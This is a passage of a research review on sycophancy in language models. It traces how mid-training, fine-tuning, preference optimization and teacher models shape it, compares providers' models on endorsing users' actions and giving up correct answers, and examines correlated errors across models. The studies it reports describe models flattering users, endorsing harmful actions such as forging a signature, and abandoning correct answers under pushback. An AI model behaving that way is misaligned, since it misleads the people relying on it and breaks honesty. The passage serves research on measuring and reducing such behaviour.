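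The base models aren't a clean starting point either. Developers increasingly end pre-training with a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data. OLMo 3's mix included reasoning written by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ, as well as Tülu 3's fine-tuning data as plain text. SmolLM3's mix consisted of reasoning written by other models. During mid-training, SmolLM3's opinion score rose from 71.4% to 96.1%, while its SycEval score fell from 65.9% to 24.5%. The mid-trained checkpoint often writes out its reasoning in its answers, so its scores are less comparable with the others.

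The three families also share data. OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 both trained on some of Tülu 3's persona data. SmolLM3's preference data combines Tülu 3's pairs with a set built from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the same two models used for OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs. Agreement between the three families is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

As a preliminary check on the upstream influence, Yang and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit posts, each with two replies written by people, one of which Reddit users preferred. The replies scored far below both the SFT data and the preference data in all three model families. In OLMo 3, for example, the preferred replies averaged −0.155.

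That fits the idea that model-written answers carry more sycophancy, but the researchers warn that part of the gap comes from people writing in a different style from chatbots. Comparing the two replies to the same post avoids most of this problem. The preferred reply scored only 0.006 to 0.010 higher, compared with 0.020 to 0.025 in the models' own preference data. Reddit users leaned in the same direction as the preference data, but more weakly. They were also mostly onlookers, who have less reason to reward agreement than the person who asked.

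Some of the fine-tuning data shows the same pattern. OpenAssistant and Aya, two collections written mostly by volunteers, scored below the average piece of training data in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. SmolLM3 trained on a version of Aya with answers from Qwen3-32B, and that version scored above the average for SmolLM3's data. But some machine-written data, such as examples of using software tools, scored lower than either OpenAssistant or the original Aya, so subject and format matter as well as authorship.

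A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers written by people and the other with answers from a frontier model, and then measure sycophancy in both before any preference training.

### Two results for OLMo 3

In Blank and colleagues' test, OLMo 3's flip rate more than doubled during DPO, but its SycEval score hardly rose. The tests differ in several ways, and the wording of the objections explains much of the gap.

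| Test of OLMo 3 | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues: objection names no answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Blank and colleagues: objection names a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| SycEval, both subjects | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, mathematics | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| SycEval, medicine | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |

The doubling appears only with objections that don't include an alternative answer, but every SycEval rebuttal includes a specific wrong one. With objections that include a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3's flip rate was already close to 100% before DPO.

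SycEval scores still had room to rise, so other differences probably matter too:

- **Timing.** In the version that Yang and colleagues ran, half the rebuttals come before the question, as a note stating the wrong answer. The model then has no earlier answer to abandon.
- **Questions.** Blank and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same, mostly easy questions. SycEval starts from whatever each checkpoint got right, and that set changes between stages.
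- **Answer format.** SycEval lets the model write several hundred words instead of a single letter, which gives it a chance to work through a sum again, and GPT-5.4 mini grades the result.

The pooled SycEval figure also combines a rise of 6.6 points in mathematics with a fall of 4.5 points in medicine.

The two studies agree about Tülu 3, whose preference stage reduced sycophancy on SycEval and under both kinds of objection. Their results for OLMo 3 are also compatible. DPO made the model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user expressed doubt, but had little effect when the user suggested a wrong answer. Nobody has tested objections that name no answer on SycEval's questions with free-form replies, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes to the gap.

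### Sycophancy in base models

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether models are sycophantic before any human feedback, a dispute that Yao and colleagues review. Perez and colleagues found that large pre-trained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist ran part of the same test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. The base model davinci sided with the user 49% of the time, while two later models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions did so more than 90% of the time. Also in 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and instruction tuning increased it.

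A base model may agree with a prompt just because it has learned to predict text, and text that begins with strong political views often continues with similar ones. This agreement would not require raters who prefer flattery or a sycophantic teacher model.

Yao and colleagues argue that the studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours, and partly because the rate at which answers change combines two quantities. The lead is how strongly the model prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. Both are in log-odds, and the model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a base model with a lead of 1.5 would switch to the user's answer after a push of 2. If fine-tuning raised the lead to 6 and the push to 4, the model would keep its answer, even though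 the user's opinion now moves it twice as far.

They measured both in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Fine-tuning and later stages made the lead about 2 to 20 times as large, which explains why released models can look more resistant than their base models when a suggestion comes with the question. Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to that of a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, the base model and its released descendant ranked the two suggestions in the same order. But part of a suggestion's effect isn't deference, because merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

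The result was different when the user challenged each model's answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, including many low-confidence ones. The released models changed more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. This behaviour was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

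Models therefore seem to learn to agree with a view in the prompt largely during pre-training, while they mostly learn to give way in conversation during fine-tuning, when they start to imitate assistants. Distillation is a more plausible source of giving way in conversation than of agreeing with the prompt. Yao and colleagues tested mainly models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and read only the answer letter, so models might behave differently in longer replies.

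### Which questions a model gives way on

A larger study seems to contradict the finding that base models hold firm in conversation. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that most models already gave in to user disagreement before post-training, which begins with SFT. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, judging an action morally wrong or acceptable, and then had the user disagree. A model may give up a verdict written for it more easily than one it reached itself. Many recent base models have also already been trained on instruction data.

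Huang and Cai measured how much more likely a model was to change its verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3, the difference was 24 percentage points at the end of the first pre-training stage and 59 points after 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instruction data. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the difference stayed low through pre-training and rose from 10 to 27 points during SFT. Several things change at once between these stages, so the study can't isolate the cause.

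Across 29 lineages, how often a model gave way under pressure typically changed by only 11 points, up or down, between the base and released versions. The questions on which it gave way changed far more. Huang and Cai tried to predict those questions from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for answers that changed even without pressure. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, predicting from its own checkpoint after DPO removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% when predicting from a model trained separately from the same base.

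Models built on the same base model can differ widely in how they respond to disagreement. In one test item, a narrator describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Hermes 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, changed its verdict 12% of the time after a neutral remark and 94% of the time after the user disagreed. For Meta's own assistant, also built on Llama 3.1, the rates were 49% and 60%.

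Preference optimization can therefore change which questions a model gives way on while leaving its average score almost unchanged. The comparison by Yang and colleagues would miss such a change because it uses averages. The result also suggests that a shared base model does little to make two assistants sycophantic on the same questions. Later training matters more, and shared preference data, judges and teachers mostly influence models at that stage. To test their influence, researchers could train different base models on the same preference pairs and check whether they give way on the same questions.

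## How sycophantic released models from different providers are

Comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of one training stage, but they include the closed products that most people use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On most tests, every company's models are sycophantic, but the rates differ greatly, sometimes between two models from the same company.

### Endorsing what users did

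Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared people with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For most prompts, GPT-4o labelled whether each answer explicitly endorsed the user's action or explicitly declined to. The endorsement rate is the share of answers that endorsed the action, leaving out those that did neither.

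The paper's headline result is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but this figure is a gap in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) listed each model's rate in a preprint with the same title. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models affirmed users' actions 87% of the time on average and people did so 39% of the time, a gap of 48 points and more than twice the rate.

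The 49 seems to be an average over three sets of prompts. The first is the advice questions, where the gap was 48 points. In the second, models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. In the third, they endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers picked posts where readers had sided against the author, and the paper reports no human rate for the harmful actions, so the advice questions are the fairest comparison with people.

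On those questions, every model endorsed users more often than people did, with rates from 77% for a small Mistral model to 94% for DeepSeek-V3. Rates varied much more on the other two sets. On the Reddit posts, they ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On the harmful actions, the same Qwen model had the lowest rate, at 22%, and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest, at 71%.

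The rates also leave out most of the answers, because 57% to 86% of replies to the advice questions, depending on the model, took no explicit position on the user's action. Across all replies, people explicitly endorsed the action about 12% of the time, and Qwen and the small Mistral model did so about as often. The models differed from people more consistently in how rarely they objected. They explicitly declined to endorse the action in 2% to 7% of their replies, compared with 19% for people.

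### Siding with both parties

Cheng and colleagues' ELEPHANT test covers the same 11 models. When asked for advice, the models avoided clear guidance 84% of the time, while people did so 21% of the time. Across three forms of social sycophancy, the models' rates averaged 47 percentage points above people's on advice and 46 points above on the Reddit posts. Gemini was the exception on the Reddit posts, where it validated posters about as often as people did and accepted their framing 21 points less often than people did.

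A model might side with a Reddit poster because it doesn't share the readers' norms, rather than because it is trying to please. The test's two-sided quarrels help distinguish these explanations, because a model with unusual norms should still side with only one party. On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of quarrels, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict.

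| Model | Endorses user's action, advice questions | Endorses user's action, harmful actions | Clears both sides of a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 29% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 67% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 24% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94% | 70% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 71% | 65% |
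| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 59% | 68% |

The four closed models cleared both sides of blame least often. Size doesn't seem to be the reason, since the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored almost the same. OpenAI said it had worked to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, and GPT-5's rate was about half of GPT-4o's. But GPT-5 accepted doubtful assumptions in users' statements about 95% of the time, more often than any other model, so a developer can apparently reduce one form of sycophancy without reducing another.

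### The effect of a user profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented people. As in their rubric experiment, a model would usually be wrong to simply endorse the user's claim. Every model answered the same messages, first without any personal information about the user.

In that condition, rates of inappropriate agreement ran from 0.18% to 47.88%. The Claude models were close to the bottom of the range.

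The researchers then placed a one-paragraph profile of the invented user directly before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rise was smallest for Claude 4.6 Opus (0.3 points) and largest for GPT-4o Mini (21.4 points).

The models' reactions may be more similar than these increases suggest, because the same change in log-odds produces a smaller rise in percentage points when a model almost never agrees inappropriately to begin with. If a model started at 0.18%, a rise of 0.3 points would increase its log-odds of agreeing by about 1. The same increase in log-odds would take a model from 30% to about 53%, a rise of 23 points. How far this explains the gap between Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-4o Mini depends on their starting rates.

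A profile of a different person made little difference to the rate of inappropriate agreement, so the rise didn't come from the mere presence of a profile. A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding reduced the rate by 1.45 points. Long conversations that revealed something about a person raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when that person wasn't the message's supposed writer. When the science conversation came between the matching profile and the message, the rate was only 2.42 points above the starting level.

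This effect arises while the model is in use, but training must have made the models susceptible to it. The cause could be shared preference data, shared teacher models or pre-training. Pre-training is a candidate because the profiles resemble the biographies in the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, and before any fine-tuning, some base models give answers that match the views of the people in those biographies. Models from different companies could then share this weakness because they are all trained on human text.

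The models also agreed inappropriately with users who seemed closed to disagreement more often (34.2% on average) than with users who invited it (14.0%). Similarly, voters in the audit of Chatbot Arena who seemed closed to disagreement had a stronger preference for validation. This is consistent with models learning the habit from people's judgments, but they could also have learned it by imitating polite conversation.

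The profiles and messages were synthetic, and the researchers designed the messages to invite agreement. The figures therefore measure how susceptible the models are to sycophancy under test conditions, not how often they flatter real users.

### A common direction and a wide spread

Some of the similarity between models comes from how the tests are designed. Every message in the 14-model comparison invites inappropriate agreement, so no model can score below zero, and it isn't surprising that all of them showed some sycophancy. The rise in all 14 models when a profile was added is more informative, because some rates could have fallen. The gap between models and people on advice questions is also more informative, because models could have been less affirming than people. Both results fit a common cause, whether it is shared training material or a preference for agreement that each company's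 models learned from its own users and raters.

The variation between models shows that a common cause doesn't determine how sycophantic a model becomes. Different starting points could explain part of the variation, as in the earlier theory. But the near-zero rates of the Claude models show that a company can almost eliminate inappropriate agreement on a given test, whatever its models inherited. Training choices probably don't explain all of the variation, because the 14 models also differ in age and size.

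### Measurements from late 2026

Comparisons of newer models find a similar mixture. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Models tend to keep their answers when they can check the user's claim, and to follow the user when checking takes a lot of effort. On personal decisions, where there is nothing to check, every model tested endorsed users' choices, but at widely varying rates.

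Huang and Zhang tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdicts on 240 short moral stories when the user objected than when the user only asked for the verdict again.

| Model | Extra changes of verdict after an opposing opinion | Extra changes after mild doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
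| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

A fourth Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, hardly changed its verdicts under either kind of pressure. So Anthropic's models vary almost as much as the whole group does, and Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 have opposite weaknesses. A single score for "Claude" or "GPT" would hide such differences. The stories have no official right answer, so a changed verdict isn't always a mistake.

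The opposing opinion also had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdict varied between attempts than on stories where it always gave the same verdict. Two models with the same average could therefore differ greatly if one of them gives varying verdicts more often.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applied ELEPHANT's measures to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that results depended on how users accessed the models. Claude and Gemini were statistically indistinguishable in how often they validated users' feelings and told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault, but they differed in how often they hedged and accepted the user's framing.

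*FIGS* tests eight models from seven developers, including models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, and is designed not to penalize empathy. A prompt that stressed facts made all eight models break fewer of the test's rules against sycophancy but more of the rules in a second set. The models share this trade-off even though their developers compete fiercely.

### Grouping models by lineage

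No published study seems to have compared released models with their known teachers, or grouped them by the preference data and judges used in their training. Blank and colleagues linked students' flip rates to their teachers', but only for models they had trained themselves. Huang and Cai followed 30 lineages, but defined them by base model rather than by the sources of later training data.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured the share of topics on which each of 17 models reversed its stance. The share ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B. The averages by model family were 40% for Mistral, 35% for Qwen, 30% for Google's open Gemma models, 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini.

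These averages are poor evidence that lineage determines sycophancy. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, yet Gemma's rate was nearly three times as high. Within Gemma, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 reversed itself on 51.7% of topics and the 9-billion-parameter version on 8.1%, which spans almost the full range of rates in the study. Models ranked higher by users' votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) were less sycophantic, so families with more small models may look worse because those models are less capable. ELEPHANT found no consistent effect of size on social sycophancy, so this explanation may apply only to whether a model holds its position.

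Chance can also make model families look different. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies on conversations in which a user pushes four times for something the model should refuse or dispute. When the researchers shuffled the company names, the names accounted for about 16% of the variation between models on average, and in 5% of shuffles they accounted for more than 26–28%. A company effect has to exceed that level to be distinguished from chance, and any effect of shared teacher models would need a similar check.

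Comparisons between Claude and models from companies accused of distilling it give, at best, mixed evidence on whether distillation spreads sycophancy. Anthropic says DeepSeek trained on Claude's outputs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed sharply from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in how often it cleared both sides of a quarrel of blame. It is unknown how much of Claude's output, if any, went into this model. DeepSeek could also have used Claude mainly for reasoning and code, then trained its model's conversational style separately.

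A proper test could start with models whose training sources are public, such as OLMo 3 Think and Instella-MoE, which learned from the same two Qwen teachers. Researchers could compare them with models of similar size and ability that had other teachers, asking all of them the same questions and raising the same objections to their answers. If teachers influence sycophancy, the two should resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, both in how often they change their answers and in which wordings of an objection change them.

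## Whether models from different providers make the same errors

Researchers have compared models from different companies question by question, but mostly for their mistakes and writing, not for sycophancy. People often treat a model from another provider as an independent second opinion, assuming that the two models learned separately. If models from different providers share far more mistakes than chance would produce, the provider's name is a poor guide to independence, and the models may also have picked up other habits, such as sycophancy, from common sources.

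### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard of mostly open models. Both leaderboards use multiple-choice exam questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the paper measures how often a pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

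HELM's questions have three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they would choose the same wrong option 33% of the time by chance, but the average pair did so 60% of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have nine wrong options, and the average pair there chose the same one 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much a pair's shared features added to its agreement.

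| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Added if the models have the same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Added if they have the same architecture | Not known | +7.6 points |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

Company and architecture mattered more among the open models. On HELM, which includes the GPT and Claude families, accuracy mattered about six times as much as company. Two models of average accuracy from different companies still gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Using their own chance-adjusted measure, Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

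Accurate models can agree on errors more often even without any shared training. They mostly miss the hardest questions, which may have one tempting wrong option. Exam collections also contain some wrong answer keys, and when accurate models all give the right answer to those questions, they are counted as making the same error.

One pair on HELM is much harder to explain this way. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the business software company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently based on the other, matched 97% of the time. Such close agreement between the Google and Writer models suggests that they are nearly the same model, or that the leaderboard recorded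 one model's answers twice. Distillation would probably leave more differences.

Shared errors also help explain Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges favour models like themselves. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, the scores of less accurate models rose. They rose most for models from the judge's own company or family, but models from other companies also scored higher.

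### Allowing for hard questions

Kim and colleagues note that their measure doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards to correct for this. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. They used item response theory, a method from exam design, which predicts each result from the test-taker and the question:

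probability of a correct response = Φ(*a* × *θ* + *d*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, *a* is how much ability matters for that item, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models pick counts as hard to reject. They subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and checked whether the differences correlated between models.

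Adjusting for question difficulty removed most of the apparent agreement, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it treats a blind spot shared by every model as a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their training. The correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

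Models in the more varied Hugging Face collection still formed two groups. The groups seemed to follow the models' developers and families, and didn't match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. This is the better evidence that training history affects errors, although the researchers inferred it from plots and did not trace any training data.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also allowed for difficulty but found that it explained little. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

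effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and an error correlation of φ = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors would not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases, the judges reported a contradiction that most annotators didn't, so the errors partly reflect a shared tendency to find contradictions.

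Kohli then simulated judges that voted independently but were less accurate on the same items. They reached about 94% accuracy, while the real panel reached 72%. Shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items more finely.

The two studies reach different conclusions largely because they define difficulty differently. Kohli treats an item as hard if people disagree about it, while Jo and colleagues treat it as hard if models get it wrong. So when all models make a mistake that few people make, Kohli counts it as excess agreement, and Jo and colleagues attribute it to the item's difficulty.

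Replacing a single AI judge with a panel from several companies may protect much less against a shared bias than the number of companies suggests. But the judges in Kohli's paper did one kind of task, and the paper's further test on preference pairs did not cover agreement with users.

### Errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chance of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The average correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

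Spiro compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that the three models work like a single forecaster with some noise. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. If half of the questions resolve as yes and two forecasters each toss a separate coin on every question to choose between 30% and 70%, their forecasts are unrelated but their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The human figures would be a fair comparison only if they came from the same questions and the same calculation.

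The shared direction of the models' errors is somewhat better evidence. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Human forecasters' errors on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release followed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five topics. Spiro therefore suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text.

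### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Most chatbot conversations have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the embeddings' similarity on a scale where 1 means identical.

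When different models answered the same request, their answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". The researchers suggested shared data pipelines and contamination from AI-written text as possible causes but did not test either.

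In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher because they share a topic, vocabulary and format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that took different ideas from the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs passed 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity.

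By that standard, the least similar pairs of models in the original study were about as alike as two different ideas on one subject, while the most similar were clearly closer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as their own pairs, so some effect remains. But the original figure in that comparison, 61%, describes repeated answers from a single model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different companies' models resemble one another.

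In the reanalysis, fifteen newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect human writing. Nobody knows how often people today would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

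### Which likeness predicts shared mistakes

Two models can express the same ideas and still fail on different questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether likeness in open-ended answers predicts shared errors elsewhere. They gave 38 models the requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and measured how different each of the 703 pairs was in two ways. One was difference in meaning, from embeddings. The other used file compression:

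distance = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

*C*(*x*) is the compressed size of answer *x*, and *C*(*xy*) is the compressed size of the two answers joined. If each answer compresses to 100 bytes and the joined text to 150, the distance is 0.5. The more patterns the answers share, the smaller the joined text compresses. Two answers can also look alike just because they use the same characters equally often, so the researchers shuffled each answer's bytes, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled versions could predict.

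They then measured shared mistakes on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one was wrong. The rate expected by chance was

expected = *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) × *h*

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates and *h* is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. If both models are wrong 40% of the time and *h* is 50%, the expected rate is 12.5%. An observed rate of 20% would then give a chance-corrected score of (0.20 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), or about 0.09. Taking *h* from the other models adjusts for questions with a tempting wrong answer.

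Pairs of models that were further apart in compression shared fewer mistakes. The average chance-corrected score fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for capability and difference in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. The correlation for difference in meaning was −0.019 after controlling for capability, with an interval that included zero.

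The effect is modest, and it depends on the shuffling step. Without shuffling, greater compression distance went with slightly more shared mistakes. The study also has no record of what the models trained on, so it can't connect the shared patterns to shared data. However, a small experiment in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) shows that training can create this kind of likeness. After a Qwen model was trained on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tool-use transcripts, its behavioural similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72.

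### What a test for sycophancy would record

These studies measure errors of fact, errors of judgment or similarity of style, but none measures shared sycophancy. Two models that make the same mistakes on history exams could still respond very differently to an insistent user, and two that share few factual errors could both praise every poem they are shown.

Shared errors could be mistaken for shared sycophancy. Models give way more often when they are unsure, so two models that are unsure about the same questions will tend to give way on the same ones, even if nothing in their training encouraged both to please users. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested four models and found that the correlation between any two models' success on individual questions was 0.40 to 0.52 before anyone tried to mislead them.

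Some questions cause errors in nearly every model. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports asking 14 models what sort of creature a water moccasin is, while the user stated a wrong opinion, worded in 21 different ways. The models abandoned the right answer in 84% of cases. The user's wrong label on such questions can be nearly right, because it names a broader or narrower category than the question asks for, so it would be a mistake to count these errors as a shared habit of flattery.

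Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. Huang and Zhang found that in the models most affected by pressure, about half of the total effect came from items the model answered with certainty.

A test of shared sycophancy would therefore need several measurements for each model and question. Researchers would ask each question several times without pressure to see how consistent the model's answer is. They would then raise the same objection to each model's correct answer and, in a separate run, make a neutral remark instead, as Huang and Cai did. This would show on which questions each model gives in to the objection.

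Two models' errors can overlap by chance, so a comparison needs to correct for that. Suppose two models each give way on 30% of questions, including 20% where both do. Both hold firm on 60%, so they behave alike on 80%. If all questions were equally hard, two unrelated models with the same 30% rate would behave alike on 58%. The chance-corrected agreement would be (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

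If half the questions are hard, and each model gives way on 50% of those but only 10% of the rest, two unrelated models would behave alike on 66% of questions. The corrected agreement then falls to about 0.41. Shared training might explain this remaining agreement if the agreement is higher between models with a common training lineage.

Jo and colleagues' work points to a problem with this step. If researchers estimated a question's difficulty from how often other models give in to the user's suggestion, they would mistake a habit that every model had learned from the same source for difficulty and remove it from the result. Estimating difficulty from answers without pressure avoids this, but it misses cases like the water moccasin, where the user's suggestion makes the question hard. Showing people the same questions and suggestions would give a baseline from outside the models, much as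 Kohli's annotators did.

The wording of the objections also has to vary, because comparisons differ on whether models share weaknesses. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), each of three models was most vulnerable to a different kind of pressure, although repeating the challenge worked least well on all of them. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that all but one of the models that process images gave way least when the user spoke with conviction, but the ranking of pressures changed when the researchers reworded the prompts.

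Praise and advice have no correct answers, so chance agreement has to be estimated from how often each model takes a given position. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models judge 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same first verdict on 66%. But GPT-4.1 cleared the poster about 80% of the time and Claude about 55%, so two models judging independently at those rates would both clear the poster on about 45% of posts. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) makes a similar correction, adjusting for the position and length of the sentences that models and human readers choose from a text. It also compares agreement between models with agreement between people.

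Researchers could try a first version of the test on existing data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the data that Cheng and colleagues released for their 2,000 Reddit posts. The data include full written answers and sycophancy labels for eight models from five developers, and one-word verdicts for all eleven models. The label for a model's written answer matched its one-word verdict only 72% of the time. Some of the disagreement between models would therefore be measurement noise, which could hide a weak effect of shared training.

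## Shared training history or shared human taste

Sycophancy could be common across AI models because people everywhere reward agreement, so any developer who trains on human feedback teaches its model to agree. It could also come from developers using the same preference datasets, AI judges and teacher models. A developer who starts again with new human feedback would probably still get a sycophantic model if the first explanation is right, but a less sycophantic one if the second is.

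### The case for shared taste

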